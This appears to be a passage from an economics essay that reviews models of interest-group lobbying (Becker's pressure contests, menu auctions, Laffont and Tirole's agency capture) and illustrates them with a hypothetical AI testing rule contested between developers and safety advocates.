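Wittman's argument also depends on voters understanding what they are paying for, and Caplan considers this its weakest point. Tullock, an economist who studied the waste caused by political contests, thought that politicians exploit voters' ignorance by hiding their favors. In his example, retold by Hillman and Ursprung, a city wants to benefit its bus drivers. Voters would notice a pay raise, so the city runs nearly empty buses on unprofitable routes, which increases the demand for drivers. Taxpayers pay for fuel and unneeded drivers, and the drivers gain less than if they received the same money in cash.

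Coate and Morris (1995), in *On The Form Of Transfers To Special Interests*, showed that politicians may use wasteful methods to benefit special interests even when voters are fully rational. Voters in their model are unsure whether a project is worthwhile and whether the politician serves the public or a special interest. A cash gift to the special interest would reveal whom the politician serves. An unnecessary project might not, because an honest politician would sometimes choose the same project. A politician who wants to be reelected may therefore choose the project over the cash gift.

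The same reasoning could apply to AI licensing. Voters would recognize a cash grant to the largest developers as a favor. They would have more trouble judging a license requirement that kept out smaller rivals, because it might also prevent accidents.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, point to two limits of this explanation. It covers only policies that would be efficient in some circumstances, since voters would see through any others. It also requires that no politician can later tax away the favored group's gain. Otherwise the government could adopt the project, recover the money, and so show that it wanted the project for its own sake.

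Baba (1997), in *Democracies and Inefficiency*, finds that the efficiency of policy also depends on the cost of informing voters. If the cost is low, policy is efficient. If it is prohibitively high, groups obtain whatever transfers they can, but they do so efficiently because they have no need to hide them. Groups use wasteful methods when voters can easily learn about a cash handout but not about a complicated policy that serves the same purpose.

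Becker and Mulligan offer a different reason why governments often choose regulation over cash payments. Cash payments look less wasteful in textbooks, but both the payments and the taxes that fund them change people's behavior in wasteful ways. When this waste is counted, a regulation may be the less wasteful way to help the same group. Becker's theory can therefore accommodate some policies that look inefficient, such as import limits. This also makes the theory harder to test, because the choice of a seemingly wasteful method refutes it only if someone has measured the waste of the alternatives.

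### The cost of the contest itself

Tullock's other objection was that lobbying uses up resources whichever side wins. In the simple contest, two people competing for the same prize together spend half its value, and ten people spend 90 percent of it. Hillman and Ursprung argue that Becker could call political redistribution efficient only because he left this spending out of the social cost. Becker acknowledged in 1985 that a full measure of efficiency should subtract what groups spend on pressure, and he suggested that groups might use limits on campaign contributions to reduce the waste.

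The omission can be large. In Bullock's simulation of a Becker contest, a subsidy costs consumers $41.93 and brings farmers $34.55, leaving a deadweight cost of $7.38. Consumers spend $41.27 on politics and farmers spend $50.15, together about twelve times the deadweight cost. Both groups would be better off if neither had lobbied. But if the farmers alone stopped lobbying, consumers would gain about $53 at the farmers' expense under Bullock's influence function.

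The testing rule has a similar problem when the whole public organizes. Its net value is $80 million, so a 62.5 percent chance of passing it is worth $50 million to society, but the two sides spend $75 million fighting over it. If all that spending were wasted, the country would be better off on average if nobody had proposed the rule. An agreement to halve both budgets would save $37.5 million and leave the odds unchanged.

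Not all lobbying is waste, since some of it pays for tests and analysis that officials can use. Tullock noticed that groups seemed to spend much less than the simple models predicted, which he attributed partly to free riding. If only a tenth of the public is organized, total spending on the testing rule falls from $75 million to about $17 million. Free riding reduces spending, but it also makes a worthwhile rule much less likely to pass.

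### The missing politician

The government in Becker's model has no aims of its own. Bullock compares it to a machine that converts pressure into policy. This assumption keeps the model simple, but real officials have convictions and want to protect their careers. If a testing rule passes, an analyst cannot tell from the influence function whether its supporters lobbied well or the committee's chair already wanted it.

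Governments may also benefit from choosing wasteful methods. The economists Drazen and Limão argue that limiting efficient transfers and using less efficient ones can improve a government's position when it bargains with interest groups.

Acemoglu and Robinson make the influence function depend on policy. In their model, farmers have more political power when there are more of them. Cash payments to existing farmers would be the efficient way to help them, but would not attract new ones. A price subsidy draws people into farming and keeps others from leaving, which protects the farmers' power to win future subsidies. Becker anticipated this issue in 1985, when he wrote that analyzing methods requires asking "whether the influence function itself depends on the methods used." If it does, the least wasteful method may lose because it does not preserve the constituency that benefits from it.

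### Tests of the model

The most direct test concerns taxes. If deadweight cost provokes resistance, people should resist efficient taxes less, and governments that rely on such taxes should grow larger. In *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, Becker and Mulligan (2003) found that countries with broad-based taxes and fairly flat rates tended to have larger governments, using a wide sample of countries from 1973 to 1990. The argument also implies that a wasteful tax system can leave taxpayers better off, because it strengthens their opposition to further spending.

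Causation could also run the other way, since a government that plans to spend heavily has good reason to adopt an efficient tax. Becker and Mulligan therefore looked at oil shocks, grants between governments and other changes in revenue or spending that came from outside the tax system. In the summary of their 1998 working paper, they suggested that spending did not cause the tax structure. In the version published in 2003, they claimed only that causation did not run solely from spending to the tax structure. The study supports the idea that waste provokes opposition from taxpayers, but it is not evidence that governments choose the least wasteful way of helping a favored group.

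Other evidence conflicts with Becker's predictions. His model implies that industries should receive less help when their workers and equipment can easily move in or out, because subsidizing them wastes more. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that textiles and other consumer goods often get more trade protection than other industries, even though their workers and equipment seem, if anything, easier to move. This pattern fits their own theory better, since people who can easily leave an industry need a stronger reason to stay.

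The evidence on group size also fits poorly with Becker's expectation that successful groups are relatively small. Acemoglu and Robinson report that some studies find larger transfers to smaller groups, but that most find size to be an advantage. The National Rifle Association, for example, gained national influence as its membership grew from one million in 1977 to 2.6 million in 1983. Acemoglu and Robinson caution that a larger membership may be a result of success as well as a cause.

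Broader historical data have not settled the matter. In their chapter, Becker and Mulligan compared the growth of taxes, spending and regulation in the United States between 1890 and 1990. They set the pressure-group model against one in which government redistributes income for social reasons and another in which it provides goods it considers worthwhile. The three models made mostly the same predictions, and no single explanation that Becker and Mulligan considered could account for the 1980s, when taxes grew while regulation declined by some measures.

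## Lobbying as an auction for policy

Becker's government has no aims of its own, so it cannot hold out for a better offer. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) modeled a decision-maker who can. Several parties promise rewards that depend on the decision, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the largest total reward. Economists have applied the model to tariffs, taxes and environmental policy because it predicts which policy will be chosen and what each group will pay.

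### Schedules of offers

In a menu auction, each group gives the policymaker a schedule of what it will pay for each possible policy. All groups submit their schedules at the same time. The policymaker adds up the offers for each policy, subtracts any personal cost of adopting it, and chooses the policy with the highest total. Each group then pays only what it promised for that policy, so a group that offered money only for a losing policy pays nothing. In the contest of the previous section, the losing side has already spent its budget.

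An explicit schedule of this kind would usually be bribery. Bernheim and Whinston also had looser understandings in mind, such as that a regulator may get an industry job after retiring. They assumed that groups know each other's gains and losses and that everyone keeps their promises.

The testing rule costs the developers $120 million and benefits the public by $200 million. Suppose the official could also choose a lighter test, which costs the developers $30 million and benefits the public by $150 million. The lighter test produces a net gain of $120 million, compared with $80 million for the full test. Assume for now that the whole public has organized and that the official cares only about money.

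Bernheim and Whinston concentrated on truthful schedules. In a truthful schedule, the difference between the payments for two policies equals the difference in the group's own gains, except where that would require a payment below zero. The public gains $50 million more from the full test than from the lighter one, so it offers $50 million more for it. With truthful schedules on both sides, the offers in millions of dollars are:

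| Policy | Public offers | Developers offer | Official would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Lighter test | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| No rule | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The totals are equal, but the official chooses the lighter test. If the official leaned toward the full test, the developers would add a cent to their offer for the lighter one, and if the official leaned toward no rule, the public would do the same. Neither side can cut its offers without getting a worse result. If the public offered a dollar less for each test, for example, the official would choose no rule.

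Truthful schedules lead to the policy with the largest joint payoff for the official and the groups that bid. If the official moves from the full test to the lighter one, the public's payment falls by what the public would lose, and the developers' payment rises to reflect what they would gain. The official's income therefore depends on each bidder's gains and losses. Bernheim and Whinston proved that this holds for any number of bidding groups. The joint payoff excludes people who don't bid, so the policy that maximizes it can still do them great harm.

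Each side pays as much for the lighter test as its participation costs the other side. Without the public, the developers would have avoided any rule and saved $30 million, so the public pays $30 million. Without the developers, the public would have obtained the full test and gained another $50 million, so the developers pay $50 million.

The policymaker earns more when the groups disagree more. Without the lighter test, the public would have to outbid the developers' $120 million to get the full test, and the policymaker would receive $120 million instead of $80 million. A policymaker who cared only about money would therefore have a reason not to offer the compromise. When a compromise wins, a group gains nothing by caring more about its favorite policy. If the full test became worth $210 million to the public, the public would still pay $30 million for the lighter test and gain $120 million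 from it, while the developers' payment would rise from $50 million to $60 million.

### Whether groups would bid truthfully

Menu auctions can have many equilibria, and in some of them a worse policy wins. Bernheim and Whinston illustrate this with two people bidding for an object that can be sold whole or in two pieces. Giving each bidder one piece would create $12 of value. But in one equilibrium, neither bids on a single piece because the other doesn't. Each offers $7 for the whole object, and it goes to a bidder who values it at only $8.

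The same thing could happen to the lighter test. Suppose the public offers $120 million only for the full test, and the developers offer $120 million only for no rule. The full test wins, and neither side can do better by changing only its own schedule. The developers would have to pay $120 million to get the lighter test, which saves them only $90 million compared with the full test. But if both sides bid truthfully, the public's net gain would rise from $80 million to $120 million, and the developers would be $40 million better off.

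There are two main arguments for expecting truthful bids. First, whatever its rivals offer, a group has a truthful schedule among its best replies, so it loses nothing by bidding truthfully. Second, Bernheim and Whinston also showed that if groups can talk to each other, even without making binding agreements, truthful outcomes are essentially the only ones that no set of groups would want to abandon for another stable arrangement. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, add that groups with full information have nothing to hide from each other. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, are less convinced, because they see no clear reason for a group in a one-time contest to adjust its offers for policies that nobody expects the government to choose.

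In *Inefficient Equilibria in Lobbying* (2001), Georg Kirchsteiger and Andrea Prat tested the assumption of truthful bidding in a laboratory. They designed a game in which truthful equilibria lead to one policy and what they called natural equilibria, in which each group offers money for at most one policy, lead to another. The policy that fits natural bidding won in 65 percent of the matches, and the one that fits truthful bidding won in fewer than 5 percent. Professional lobbyists deal with each other repeatedly and may compromise more easily than people in an experiment, but the result is still a serious problem for a theory whose claim to efficiency depends on truthful bids. It also suggests that a lighter test could fail just because both sides put all their money behind their first choice.

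### A policymaker who also cares about the public

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a paper published in its final form in 1994, turned the menu auction into a model of trade policy. Their policymaker wants contributions, which can help pay for a reelection campaign, but also cares about the welfare of the public. The policymaker maximizes

G = C + a × W

where C is the total contributions from all groups, W is the welfare of the whole population, including the members of the groups, and a is the value the policymaker places on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. At a = 0.5, the policymaker would give up one dollar of contributions for two dollars of public welfare.

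In the testing example with only two options, the full test or no rule, passing the rule raises W by $80 million. Let b be the most that the rule's supporters can offer, in millions of dollars. The developers can offer up to 120, so the rule passes if

b + 80 × a > 120

If the whole public organizes, b is 200 and the rule passes for any a. If advocates can offer only 20, the developers block the rule whenever a is below 1.25. The table shows the results for several values of a, with payments in millions of dollars.

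| Value of a | No advocates | Advocates can offer 20 | Whole public organizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blocked; developers pay almost nothing | Blocked; developers pay 20 | Passes; public pays 120 |
| 0.5 | Blocked; developers pay 40 | Blocked; developers pay 60 | Passes; public pays 80 |
| 1 | Blocked; developers pay 80 | Blocked; developers pay 100 | Passes; public pays 40 |
| 1.4 | Blocked; developers pay 112 | Passes; advocates pay 8 | Passes; public pays 8 |
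| 2 | Passes; nobody pays | Passes; nobody pays | Passes; nobody pays |

At a = 0.5, the official gives $80 million of lost welfare the same weight as $40 million in contributions. The developers must therefore pay $40 million to offset the lost welfare and another $20 million to match the advocates' offer, for a total of $60 million. The advocates lose and keep their money, but without their offer the developers would have paid only $40 million. A losing lobby can thus make it more expensive to block a rule, provided the official believes the lobby would pay.

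To win at a = 0.5, the advocates would need to offer more than $80 million, four times what they have. They could instead try to raise a above 1.25. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman 2000) summarizes a later model in which two parties compete for votes and use contributions to pay for advertising. The parties give more weight to the welfare of knowledgeable voters when there are more such voters and when advertising sways other voters less. Teaching voters what a testing rule does could therefore help its supporters more than another contribution would.

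Advocates may also be able to offer something worth more to the official than it costs them. Bernheim and Whinston found that a group that can reward the policymaker cheaply has more influence, as if its stake were larger. At a = 0.5, the rule passes if public praise costs a respected organization $20 million to arrange but is worth more than $80 million to the official.

### The formula for tariffs

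Grossman and Helpman applied their model to a country too small to affect world prices. Some of its industries have lobbies and others don't, for reasons outside the model. In the version that Imai and colleagues set out, the tariff on an industry's product satisfies

t / (1 + t) = [(I − s) / (a + s)] × (z / e)

Here t is the tariff as a fraction of the world price. The variable I equals 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the share of the population that belongs to industries with lobbies. As before, a is the government's weight on welfare. The ratio z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports of the same product, and e is the elasticity of import demand, the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 percent.

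If a = 1, s = 0.2, z = 1 and e = 2, an industry with a lobby gets a tariff of 50 percent. If e were 4, the tariff would be only 20 percent, because imports would shrink more and the deadweight cost would be larger. Becker similarly predicts that wasteful transfers will be smaller. A high z raises the tariff, because large domestic producers gain more from a higher price and the country loses less from taxing a small volume of imports.

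For an industry with no lobby, the formula gives a negative tariff. With the same numbers and e = 2, the government subsidizes competing imports by about 8 percent, because the owners of other industries buy the product and their lobbies push for a lower price. If every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, s equals 1 and all tariffs are zero. Each lobby still wants protection for its own industry, but the other lobbies bid against it on behalf of everyone who would pay the higher price.

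Dixit and colleagues examined what happens when groups can also lobby for direct cash transfers, which create no deadweight loss. Under fairly mild assumptions, the lobbies use only these transfers and compete so intensely that the government captures all the gains. The lobbies would all be better off if they could agree in advance not to seek cash, even though they would then turn back to wasteful policies like production subsidies. An industry may therefore prefer a wasteful favor even when it has no need to hide the favor from voters.

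### What the trade data show

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested the formula on US nontariff barriers, such as quotas and antidumping duties, in 1983. They avoided tariffs because governments set those through international negotiation, which the model leaves out. They measured the share of each manufacturing industry's trade that the barriers covered, and counted an industry as organized if its campaign contributions exceeded a threshold.

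The pattern broadly fit the model. Among industries without lobbies, those facing more imports had more protection. The opposite held among industries with lobbies, as the formula predicts, but the evidence for this was statistically weak. Adding other common explanations, such as unionization and seller concentration, did not significantly improve the fit.

Goldberg and Maggi estimated that the government gave welfare a surprisingly high weight of 0.98 in its decisions and contributions a weight of 0.02, so a, the ratio of the two, equals 49. The 95 percent confidence interval for the welfare weight, 0.97 to 0.99, corresponds to values of a between about 32 and 99. In a working paper, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) had estimated that a was between 50 and 88. Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay (2000) also used US data and estimated a welfare weight close to 1.

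These estimates are hard to believe. At a = 49, the developers would have to offer more than $3.9 billion to block a testing rule that costs them $120 million, and advocates would need to spend nothing. Sugar farmers would have to pay $49 billion a year to make up for their program's deadweight cost of about $1 billion, though they gain at most $2.7 billion from it.

The size of contributions suggests that governments put little weight on welfare. In this model, a lobby without rivals pays just enough to compensate the government for the loss of welfare, so the weight a equals the payment divided by the loss. If the developers could pay $4 million to block the testing rule, and blocking it reduced welfare by $80 million, a would be only 0.05. In *Protection for Sale without Aggregation Bias*, Solleder, Silvy and Olarreaga (2023) contrast the weight of about 1 in Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's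 estimates with a rough calculation in the same paper that puts it at 0.0018.

Part of the explanation, according to Imai and colleagues, is that the usual tests infer a from the pattern of trade barriers and make little use of the amounts that lobbies gave. Low barriers therefore imply that the government cares a great deal about welfare, even if it sells the barriers it does grant for small contributions. In a 2005 study of foreign lobbying for access to the US market, Kee and colleagues used contribution data directly and found that the government valued contributions about five times as much as welfare (a = 0.2).

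A more recent explanation is that the data were not detailed enough. Governments set tariffs on narrowly defined products, but researchers usually had production figures only for whole industries. When Solleder and colleagues (2026) used a new dataset on production at the level of individual tariffs, the average estimated weight on welfare across 142 countries fell by 77 percent. If the US estimate of 0.98 fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.23, which corresponds to an a of roughly 0.3. The developers could then block the testing rule for $44 million, even if advocates could offer $20 million.

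### Whether the tests support an auction

Even a good fit to the tariff formula is weak evidence that governments auction policy, because Goldberg and Maggi derived the same tariffs by assuming that lobbies and the government bargain and divide the gains. Contributions could be used to distinguish an auction from a negotiation, but Goldberg and Maggi found that the model makes no simple prediction about them.

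Imai and colleagues also show that a much simpler process could produce the same results. In a simulation they describe, the government limits imports once they pass a fixed level, but only for industries organized enough to ask, and no one offers money for policy. The standard statistical test, run on the simulated data, still gave estimates close to those of Goldberg and Maggi and of Gawande and Bandyopadhyay.

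Deciding which industries have lobbies is another problem. In the model, a well-organized industry may contribute very little if it faces heavy imports, so a cutoff based on contributions can misclassify it. To avoid this, Imai and colleagues looked at industries with unusually high protection for their circumstances. According to the model, most of these should have lobbies, and protection among them should rise with the ratio of domestic output to imports, but in Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data it mostly fell.

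One study also found support for the formula in European Union tariffs, where it arguably should not hold because the law prohibits campaign contributions to the officials who set them. The contributions may be hidden, but Imai and colleagues suggest that the result could also be spurious. The evidence best supports the claim that organized industries get different treatment from unorganized ones, which Olson and Stigler would also have expected.

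*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, more directly challenged the idea that contributions buy policy. It noted that contributions are tiny compared with the value of the policies at stake, and argued that giving is mainly a form of political participation. Contributions might also buy a meeting with a legislator, without any promise about the result. But small payments do not rule out an auction. A company with no rival bidder has to offer only enough to overcome the official's own reluctance, which may be very little if *a* is small.

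### Groups that do not know what their members want

The basic menu auction has no free riding, so ten million citizens can bid their full stake as easily as one company can. Lefebvre and Martimort (2019), in *When Olson Meets Dahl*, consider this implausible and add Olson's free-rider problem to the auction. The title also refers to Robert Dahl, a political scientist who was more optimistic about competition among groups.

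In one model, two opposed groups bid for a policy, but only the members know how much they care about it. Before bidding, each group must decide how much each member should contribute. Members who expect to be charged more if they admit to a strong interest have a reason to understate it. To get honest answers, the group has to let the members who care most pay less than the policy is worth to them. It therefore raises less money and pushes for a smaller change in policy. If this problem is severe enough, the group does not form at all.

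The failure comes from the possibility that some members of a large group have no stake, not from size alone. Suppose everyone knows that each of ten million citizens gains at least $5 from the testing rule. The group could ask each citizen for $5 and raise up to $50 million without finding out who gains more. But if some citizens might gain nothing, anyone can claim to be one of them. In a very large group, one such claim barely affects the result, so everyone has a reason to make it, and the group collects nothing.

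AI safety advocates are probably closer to the second case. Many people doubt that a testing rule would do them any good, and no record could prove them wrong. A developer would find it harder to persuade the others that it had no stake, since they know roughly what compliance would cost. Lefebvre and Martimort focus on members who understate their interest and say less about people who never join, so the free riding that Olson described could weaken the public further.

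Weakness on one side also lowers what the other side pays. If advocates can offer only $10 million for the testing rule instead of $20 million, the developers' price at a = 0.5 falls from $60 million to $50 million. Organizational problems therefore save the groups money and reduce the policymaker's income, which may be another reason the sums in politics are small. Advocates facing a stronger opponent also need larger contributions to change anything, and asking members for more gives those members more reason to understate their interest. This means industry could weaken an advocacy group's fundraising just by becoming better organized.

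### When officials must work for a reform

In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort model a policymaker who can make a reform more likely to pass by working for it, for instance by persuading colleagues. Nobody else can see how hard the policymaker tries, so groups can base their payments only on whether the reform passes.

This alone would not prevent an efficient outcome if money could flow in both directions. A group could make the policymaker share fully in its gains and losses by paying after a good result and collecting after a bad one. But a policymaker will not compensate a group for a defeat. When groups can only pay, they have to offer a reward for success that more than compensates the policymaker for the effort. A larger reward produces more effort, but the group also pays it in cases where the reform would have passed with a smaller one, so it offers too little for an efficient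 outcome.

Suppose, for example, that raising the reform's chance of passage to p costs the official $50 million × p² in effort, and that one group would gain $60 million if it passed. The combined expected gain of the group and the official is largest when the chance is 60 percent. But the group does best for itself by promising the official $30 million if the reform passes, and the official then raises the chance to only 30 percent.

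If two allied groups share the same $60 million gain equally and make separate promises, each offers only $10 million, because each would like the other to pay for the official's effort, and the chance falls to 20 percent. If one group stands to gain $50 million and the other $10 million, the first promises $25 million and the second promises nothing but still benefits from the resulting 25 percent chance. Combining the groups would restore the 30 percent chance. The basic menu auction cannot explain why allies form coalitions to win a policy, since in that model they would get the same policy by bidding separately.

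Opposed groups face another obstacle. If developers promise the official $25 million should the testing rule fail, advocates must promise more than that for its success before the official has any financial reason to work for it. Advocates with a stake of $20 million would therefore make no offer, whereas in the basic auction their losing offer still raised the price developers paid.

### Officials with private views

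Policymakers also know things about themselves that lobbyists don't. An official may privately favor the testing rule, or dread the work of enforcing it. *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025) gives the first general analysis of menu auctions in which the policymaker has such private information. Earlier work usually assumed that payments change smoothly with policy. Martimort and Stole also allow payments to jump, and find that private information still distorts policy in the same basic way.

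A group that cannot tell how reluctant an official is will overpay anyone who would have agreed for less. To limit this, it reduces its offers and may give up on the most reluctant officials. Each group ignores how its smaller offers also weaken the inducement its allies were counting on. Martimort and Stole compare the result to overusing a common resource. The distortion is greater than if the groups cooperated, and when there are extremely many groups, their combined influence can disappear.

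How a stake is divided among groups therefore affects policy, unlike in the original auction. In their example of several groups paying for a public good, the policymaker provides more of it when the same total stake is divided more unequally. A safety movement with one dominant organization could therefore have more influence than one with many equal organizations, unless the equal organizations agree to make a joint offer.

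## Opposing groups when the regulator's information can be hidden

In a menu auction, groups pay an official for a policy, and everyone knows what each policy would do. But legislators often have to rely on an agency for the facts, and the agency may not mention an inconvenient finding. A group that benefits from this silence may be willing to pay for it. Laffont and Tirole modeled such payments in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (working paper 1988, published 1991). They found that pressures from two groups with opposite aims do not always offset each other and can add up, leaving the public worse off than if only one group had organized.

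### A firm, an agency and Congress

The model has three levels, with Congress at the top, an agency below it, and a firm at the bottom. The firm is the only supplier of some product. It knows whether its costs are low or high, and it can reduce them through effort that nobody else observes. The agency investigates the firm and sometimes finds proof of whether it is the low-cost or high-cost type. Congress then decides how much the firm produces and what it is paid, based on the agency's report and the final costs in the firm's accounts.

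Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's information is hard evidence, meaning proof that Congress can check. The agency can show this proof or claim that it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence. Since investigations sometimes fail, Congress cannot tell whether an agency that reports nothing is hiding what it found.

Groups can reward the agency's officials by offering them future jobs, having friendly legislators apply pressure, or not criticizing them in public. These favors usually cost the group more than they are worth to the official. The extra cost per dollar of benefit is the group's transfer cost, which also includes the cost of organizing its members. A group with a transfer cost of 1 spends $2 to give an official a benefit worth $1. A scattered public will typically have a higher transfer cost than a company.

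Congress in this model wants what is best for society. Laffont and Tirole call this an oversimplification, since groups also influence legislators, but the assumption lets them study the agency separately. They suggest that "the agency" could stand for an agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for the other legislators.

### What silence is worth to the firm

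In an invented example, a power company's initial costs are equally likely to be $52 or $62 per megawatt-hour. The effort of cutting them by e dollars per megawatt-hour is as bad for the company as losing e²/2 million dollars. The agency finds proof of the initial costs half the time.

Suppose the agency reports nothing, and Congress asks a high-cost company to cut its costs by $12, to $50. Congress must pay the company $72 million for the effort. But a low-cost company could pretend to have high costs, reach $50 with a cut of only $2, and collect the same $72 million for effort worth $2 million. To prevent this, Congress has to pay an honest low-cost company $70 million more than its effort is worth. Economists call this profit from private knowledge an information rent. If the agency proves that costs are low, Congress can pay only for the company's actual effort, and the rent disappears.

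The company therefore has a stake of $70 million in keeping that proof from Congress. If its transfer cost is 1, it can offer the officials benefits worth up to $35 million. Congress must make honesty at least as rewarding. In simplified notation, the condition is

(1 + c) × B ≥ R

where c is the company's transfer cost, B is the agency's bonus for proving that costs are low, and R is the rent. In this example, Congress has to pay a bonus of $35 million.

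Few governments would pay officials so much, but Congress can also shrink the rent by demanding a smaller cost cut from a company that claims to have high costs. If nobody could influence the agency, Congress would ask for a cut of $14.25, and the rent would be $92.5 million. Because the company might buy the agency's silence, Congress asks for only $12. This makes electricity more expensive to produce, but it gives the company less to gain from hiding the proof. The company would therefore be better off if it could not influence the agency.

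Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, describes how governments reduce such stakes in practice by giving officials rigid rules instead of discretion. In procurement, for instance, an official may have to give price the most weight, because a judgment about quality is easier to slant toward a favored bidder.

### What silence is worth to environmentalists

Now suppose that each megawatt-hour causes $4 of pollution damage to local residents, who neither buy the electricity nor pay the taxes that support the company. These residents, whom Laffont and Tirole call environmentalists, want the company to produce less.

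Only proof of high costs affects the environmentalists, because Congress wants the same output from a low-cost company whether or not it has proof. Once Congress has proof that a company's costs are high, it no longer has to worry that a low-cost company is pretending to have high costs, so it can demand a much larger cut in costs. Electricity then becomes cheaper to produce, and Congress orders more of it. If the environmentalists have no influence, a high-cost company produces 15 million megawatt-hours when the agency reports nothing and 18.75 million when the agency proves that the company's costs are high. The extra output causes $15 million of damage.

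To stop the environmentalists from buying silence, Congress must satisfy a second condition:

(1 + c′) × B′ ≥ D

Here c′ is the environmentalists' transfer cost, B′ is the agency's bonus for proving that costs are high, and D is the extra damage that follows from the proof. With a transfer cost of 3, the environmentalists could offer officials up to $3.75 million to hide the proof. Congress again responds partly by paying a bonus and partly by reducing the stake, which it does by narrowing the gap between the two output levels. It orders a little less when it has proof and a little more when it does not.

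### How the two pressures add up

The table shows the best policy for Congress as more groups become able to influence the agency. Output is for a high-cost company, in millions of megawatt-hours, and money is in millions of dollars. The last column compares expected social welfare with the first row.

| Who can influence the agency | Output without proof | Output with proof | Low-cost company's rent | Environmentalists' stake | Expected loss to society |
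|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.25 | 18.75 | 92.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Company only | 15 | 18.75 | 70 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Company and weakly organized environmentalists (transfer cost 3) | 15.25 | 18.5 | 72.5 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Company and well-organized environmentalists (transfer cost 1) | 15.5 | 18.25 | 75 | 11 | 2.9 |

These figures come from solving Laffont and Tirole's equations for a market where the price is 80.2 − 1.5q when output is q, and where raising a dollar in taxes costs society $1.25.

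When environmentalists are better organized, the company's rent rises from $70 million to $75 million. Congress now orders more electricity when the agency reports nothing, to reduce the environmentalists' stake. With more output, each dollar cut from the unit cost saves more in total, so Congress asks a high-cost company for a larger cut. The larger cut increases what a low-cost company can gain by pretending to have high costs, so Congress must leave it a larger rent.

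In Laffont and Tirole's model, the company wants to conceal proof of low costs, and the environmentalists want to conceal proof of high costs. The two groups never cooperate, but Laffont and Tirole call them "objective accomplices" because both benefit when Congress is uninformed. In Becker's model, by contrast, stronger pressure from one side reduces what the other side gets.

In this example, the environmentalists gain nothing from organizing. Compared with when only the company has influence, a high-cost company produces half a million megawatt-hours less when there is proof and half a million more when there is none. The two cases are equally likely, so expected pollution stays the same, while taxpayers pay for a larger rent and a second bonus. But the company's influence helps the environmentalists, because it leads Congress to order less electricity when it has no proof.

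Congress prevents bribes in all of these cases because it can reward the agency more cheaply than the groups can. Laffont and Tirole consider this reasonable for developed economies, and cite estimates that raising a dollar in taxes costs the United States about 30 cents on top of the dollar. The damage comes from the precautions Congress takes, such as weaker incentives to cut costs and less discretion for the agency. This makes the theory hard to test, since a legislature might write cautious rules for many other reasons.

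### Groups that want the truth known

Electricity consumers want more output, and Congress orders more when it has proof, so they would never pay the agency to hide it. Laffont and Tirole conclude that consumers have no power in this model, in the sense that Congress does not have to adjust its policy for the possibility that they organize. Consumers would be willing to pay the agency to tell the truth, but Congress already pays it enough to do so. The agency also cannot extract money from consumers by threatening to hide the proof, because it would lose its bonus if it carried out the threat. An agency known for carrying out such threats might succeed.

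Environmentalists, too, lose their power if the question is how much pollution the company should clean up. Suppose output is fixed and Congress must decide how much cleaning equipment to order. Proof that cleaning costs are low leads Congress to order more, which is what environmentalists want, so they gain nothing if the agency hides it. Tirole makes the same comparison between an industrial project that pollutes and a project that reduces pollution. Environmentalists could gain by getting the agency to suppress evidence that the polluting project is profitable, but not evidence that the pollution-reducing project is cheap. An organization can therefore have power over one decision and none over the other, even with the same members and money.

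The result also changes if Congress can announce that it will buy electricity only from a low-cost company. Pretending to have high costs would then mean closing down, so a low-cost company would earn no rent and have no reason to hide its costs. Stronger interest groups make this policy more attractive, because they make it more expensive to keep a high-cost company open. Better-organized environmentalists could thus cost the company its entire rent. In the numerical example, however, refusing to buy from a high-cost company would cost society about $78 million on average, so Congress would keep it open.

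Laffont and Tirole mention another exception in a note. In their model, lowering a non-industry group's transfer cost always reduces welfare, but they note that better organization may raise welfare if the group acts as a watchdog, bringing information about the industry and checking on the agency. In the main model, the agency's chance of finding proof depends only on its budget, and no group can search for evidence or take it directly to Congress. Many advocacy groups try to do both, some with legal powers, so the finding that truth-seeking groups have no power applies only where the agency is the sole source of evidence.

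### When nobody can prove the truth

When the agency has hard evidence, Congress can reward it for producing the proof and does not need to set one group against another. Laffont and Tirole found a countervailing group useful only when information is soft, meaning that someone knows the truth but cannot prove it to Congress.

In their example, a company has two groups of customers, one of which is cheaper to serve. Congress wants that group to pay less, but only the company and its customers know which group it is. The customers who are more expensive to serve may pay the company to report that they are the cheaper group.

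Suppose that being named as cheap is worth $10 million to either group, and both have a transfer cost of 1, meaning that each $1 of benefit to the company costs the group $2. The expensive group can then offer the company benefits worth at most $5 million for lying. Lying also costs the company $2 million, because it has to work harder to meet a cost target based on the wrong group. The cheap group can therefore keep the company honest with a benefit worth $3 million. This costs the group $6 million, less than the $10 million it would lose from the lie.

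Congress cannot make this payment itself because it sees only which group the company names. If it paid the company for naming the first group, the company would do so whether or not it was true. The cheap customers' only advantage over Congress is that they know the truth, so they can withhold payment if the company lies.

Even then, Congress may prefer to charge everyone the same price. This removes both groups' reason to influence the company but makes one group subsidize the other. Laffont and Tirole found that a uniform price is best when the difference in costs is small. Letting the group that is cheaper to serve pay for honesty is best when its transfer cost is close to the cost of raising taxes. An advocacy group is therefore useful in this role only if it knows something the legislature doesn't and can reward honesty at a reasonable cost.

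### Rivals who have evidence of their own

Opposing groups do more good in models where they hold evidence themselves and can show it to the decision-maker. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985, published in final form in 1986) examined the common belief that competition between such groups brings out all the relevant information. Groups in its model can hide evidence but cannot falsify it.

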